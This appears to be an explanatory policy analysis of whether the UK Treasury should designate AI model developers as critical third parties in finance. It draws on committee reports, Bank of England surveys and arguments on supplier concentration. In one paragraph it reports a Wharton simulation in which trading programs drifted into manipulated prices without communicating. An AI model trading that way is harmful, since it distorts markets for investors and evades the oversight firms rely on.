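The Treasury Committee began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. The Bank of England and the FCA told it that the Treasury could designate certain AI providers, according to Pinsent Masons. The committee also asked technology companies what designation would mean for them. The biggest providers expected to become critical third parties and supported the regime, Financial Institutions News reported. AWS and Google Cloud were among them, so their support is weak evidence that a company that only develops models would support designation. Anthropic told the committee about a version of its Claude model that connects financial institutions to their data suppliers and keeps people involved at set checkpoints. Meta had no specific strategy for finance.

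According to UK Parliament's transcript, Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, said in evidence in October 2025 that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the complexity of the models they used. He also warned about herding, which happens when many firms make the same trades at once.

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, made three main recommendations: that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, that regulators run stress tests based on AI, and that the FCA explain how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

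The authorities replied in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Treasury pointed out that financial firms must already manage the risks of their technology, including AI. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument for designation, because no single bank can manage the risk created by dozens of others relying on the same model.

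Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, sounded more patient after the July designations than her committee had in January, when it wanted the major AI providers designated within a year. According to HSF Kramer, she thought ministers might eventually have to consider adding individual AI companies, because finance was using AI more and more. She may have felt that designating Google and Microsoft partly met the committee's request, since both sell AI.

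### How far finance relies on the same AI suppliers

The latest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported in November that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. These last figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. About 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole industry.

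The same survey found that 80% of firms used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

The 79% mostly describes computing, not models. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named but only 44% of the model providers. Financial firms were therefore spreading their custom more widely for models than for cloud services, at least two years ago. (Hillier also used the figure of 73% in November 2025, for cloud services across the UK. If she took it from this survey, it covers only finance.)

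More recent data on models are international. According to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The first two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents used both OpenAI's and Google's. Using both could make it easier to switch in an emergency, but a bank that uses one model to check payments and another to write software can't necessarily swap them.

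### How far the existing designations reach

Suppose an AI developer supplies one model to 40 UK financial firms. The regulators' existing powers depend on how each firm gets the model.

| How the firm gets the model | Firms | What the regulators can already reach |
|---|---|---|
| Through a designated cloud provider, which runs the model on its own machines | 22 | The hosted model, if they consider it systemic, and the developer indirectly |
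| Directly from the developer, which rents computers from a designated cloud provider | 12 | The rented computers, if they consider that service systemic |
| Inside another company's product, such as customer service software | 6 | Only the parts that run on a designated provider's cloud, with the same condition |

A hosted model can be part of a systemic third party service because the definition is not limited to particular kinds of technology. The regulators could add a hosted model to a cloud provider's list of systemic services without new regulations from the Treasury. They could also treat the model, the database it reads and the login system in front of it as one connected service. The lists are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any AI.

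The developer could then be a Key Nth party provider, if it is essential to the service. It may not be, because a cloud provider with a copy of the model on its own machines might be able to keep running it for some time even if the developer's systems failed. But the cloud provider would still depend on the developer to correct faults, and probably for permission to keep selling the model, without which the service would end. A developer that only licenses its model could still qualify, because a Key Nth party provider does not have to supply a service.

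The cloud provider would then have its usual supply chain duties towards the developer, but the regulators still couldn't give the developer a direction or censure it. This indirect route also wouldn't cover the 12 firms that buy directly from the developer. If the developer's own software failed while its rented computers kept working, the cloud provider would have little to report.

Some banks instead download "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run them on their own computers. The developer can't switch these copies off, but it can't repair them all either. A designation would give the regulators little control over copies that banks already have.

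### A missing model and a mistaken one

A shared model can cause trouble by becoming unavailable or by leading many firms to make the same mistake. The resilience rules deal mainly with unavailability.

A power cut, a cyber-attack or a legal dispute might make a model unavailable. The developer might also turn it off after discovering that it was dangerous. According to UK Finance, the Financial Policy Committee considered in its July report whether a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. A developer designated as a critical third party would have to prepare for such an interruption with its customers if the service were systemic. A sudden shutdown for safety reasons would be a difficult case, because the developer could protect the public by turning off a model that banks needed to make payments.

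The regulators' supervisory statement for critical third parties, SS6/24, uses reliance on the same AI model as an example of a common vulnerability. Suppose ten investment funds each hold £2 billion of government bonds and ask the same model how to respond to bad economic news. If it recommends selling 10% and they all follow the advice, they will try to sell £2 billion of bonds on the same morning. If they used different models and only three recommended selling 10%, the total would be £600 million. The advice might be wrong, but it might also be sensible for one fund and harmful when all ten follow it.

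AI programs can also influence each other. 凤凰网 reported that Wharton School researchers simulated trading programs that responded to one another's trades, and found that the programs could gradually arrive at manipulated prices without communicating. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, which limits this danger for now, but people who take advice from the same model can still make the same trades.

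The rules cover some mistakes. The change management requirement would apply if a badly tested update made a systemic model start blocking legitimate payments, and the provider would have to report the incident if the disruption was serious. But a developer could satisfy the rules by keeping its model always available, secure and carefully updated, and the model could still lead ten funds to sell the same bonds. Designating the developer would do little to prevent this, so the authorities would probably have to act through the funds, for example by asking how much they rely on one model and whether anyone checks its advice.

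### What the official reviews found in 2026

The Mills Review, an independent study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, came out shortly before the first designations (Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026)). According to HSF Kramer's summary, the review predicted that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. The review also found that concentration among model developers, cloud providers and other technology suppliers might become a more important source of systemic risk. It urged the FCA's board to consider coordinating the rules for firms' resilience more closely with those for critical third parties, which could help the regulators notice shared dependencies.

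The Financial Policy Committee concentrated more on attacks. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* described AI models as increasingly able to find software weaknesses and exploit them on a large scale, over several stages of an attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses first, but they then have to make repairs more often, and each hurried repair could itself cause an outage. The committee wanted firms and authorities to reconsider whether their plans for recovering from a severe attack, and the resilience of key technology providers, were still good enough. It also thought the new dangers made it more important to implement the critical third parties regime.

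This is an argument for overseeing suppliers that hackers might attack, such as cloud companies. It is a much weaker argument for designating AI developers, because a hacker can attack a British bank with a model that no British bank uses. The legal test concerns the failure or disruption of services a company provides to financial firms, not the damage criminals might do with its products.

The two dangers could be connected, though. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury urged firms to find and fix weaknesses faster and to consider AI-enabled defences to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). This is sensible advice for each bank, but if 20 banks came to rely on one developer's model to detect intruders, losing that model during an attack would leave all 20 more exposed.

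The committee was more worried in its next report, which the Bank of England published on 26 November. It noted that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and when they interact. It said these developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers. This concern about common providers is closer to the purpose of designation than the committee's earlier warnings about hackers.

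The Bank has ways to respond besides designation. UK Finance reported that it is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, schemes in which testers attack financial firms' systems as real hackers might. The scenarios would emphasise attacks on many firms at once and leave less time to respond. The Bank and the PRA also planned to consult on rules for technology and cyber risk before the end of 2026. The Bank expects important technology suppliers to be resilient whether or not the Treasury has designated them, although it has to pursue this mostly through their customers.

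Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). British regulators would have the same difficulties overseeing an American AI developer as overseeing the American cloud groups, including getting information from a foreign parent company.

### Applying the legal test to a developer

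The Treasury would have to decide whether the hypothetical developer's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Its forty customers, including several large banks, would get the regulators' attention, but how those customers use the model matters more.

Suppose first that all 40 customers use it to summarise documents and draft emails. A one-day failure would slow staff down, but it would probably not threaten the financial system, even with 400 customers.

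Now suppose that six of the largest banks also use the model to check payments for fraud. Together they handle 10 million payments a day, and simpler software picks out 2% of them, or 200,000, for the model to examine. If the model fails, the banks' staff can check 10,000 of these by hand, so the banks must delay the other 190,000 or let them through unchecked. A long outage could leave many people unable to pay for things or give criminals a chance to commit fraud, and customers might start to doubt the banks. The developer could plausibly meet the test almost entirely because of these six of its 40 customers.

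The regulators would also ask whether the banks had an alternative. A bank can probably replace a model faster than it can move a large database to another cloud, because the model may not hold much of the bank's data. The bank would still have to check that the new model caught as many frauds, blocked no more honest customers and worked with its other software. If it had already run these checks, it might switch within an hour. If all six banks planned to switch to the same second developer, that developer might not have enough computers to serve them all.

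### The case for designating developers now

Under the legal test, the Treasury doesn't have to wait for a developer to have a serious outage, or show that one is likely.

Designation also takes a long time to produce results. If the regulators recommended a developer in January 2027 and the Treasury kept to its usual timetable, designation would come in about July. The developer would then have until July 2028 to finish its maps and first tests. If the Mills Review is right about 2030, this would leave less than two years to correct any problems the tests revealed.

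The strongest argument for designating AI companies may be that it would give regulators better information. Most firms in the 2026 survey relied on assurances from their AI suppliers, and only about a quarter understood the systems well. A bank can ask a developer how it tests updates or when it would shut a model down, but it may not get a useful answer. Designation would let the regulators demand one. It would also let them examine the developer as a whole, which is difficult when each cloud provider can tell them only about its own copy of the model.

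In *Agents of Change* (2026), the technology trade association techUK also called for progress on the regime and greater transparency from technology providers. It wanted financial firms to map their dependencies and plan how to replace suppliers. This does not necessarily mean it wanted the Treasury to designate AI developers.

### The case for waiting

There is no public evidence that an essential British financial service would stop if one developer's model failed. The survey shows that firms buy many of their most important AI systems from outsiders, but a system can be important to a firm without being important to the country's payments. The 53% covers AI suppliers of all kinds, so it is not the market share of a few model developers. Only 2% of firms give agents much autonomy, so staff may be able to take over many tasks if a model fails.

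The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of companies, and the regulators are still learning to oversee the first nine. An AI developer can lose its lead faster than a cloud provider can, because banks find it easier to try a new model than to move their databases. The Treasury could therefore put a developer through months of assessment and then find that banks had switched to a competitor. It can remove a designation, but the company and the regulators would already have spent money on the process.

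Designation might also work against efforts to give banks more choice. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that techUK published a paper in late November on how greater competition in AI and cloud computing could help financial firms. Compliance costs would be small for the largest developers, but could seriously burden a small one that served a few important banks.

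Finally, better evidence will come from the registers of suppliers, which start in March 2027. A bank that buys customer service software might then have to list the developer of the model it uses. The registers could show that many banks unknowingly depend on the same developer, or that they depend mostly on the clouds that the regulators already oversee.

On the public evidence, waiting for the registers seems reasonable for developers whose models mostly help staff write and search. Waiting would be harder to defend if the regulators already knew that several large banks could not check their payments without one company's model. The Treasury would then have enough evidence to start an assessment now, although the registers would add detail.
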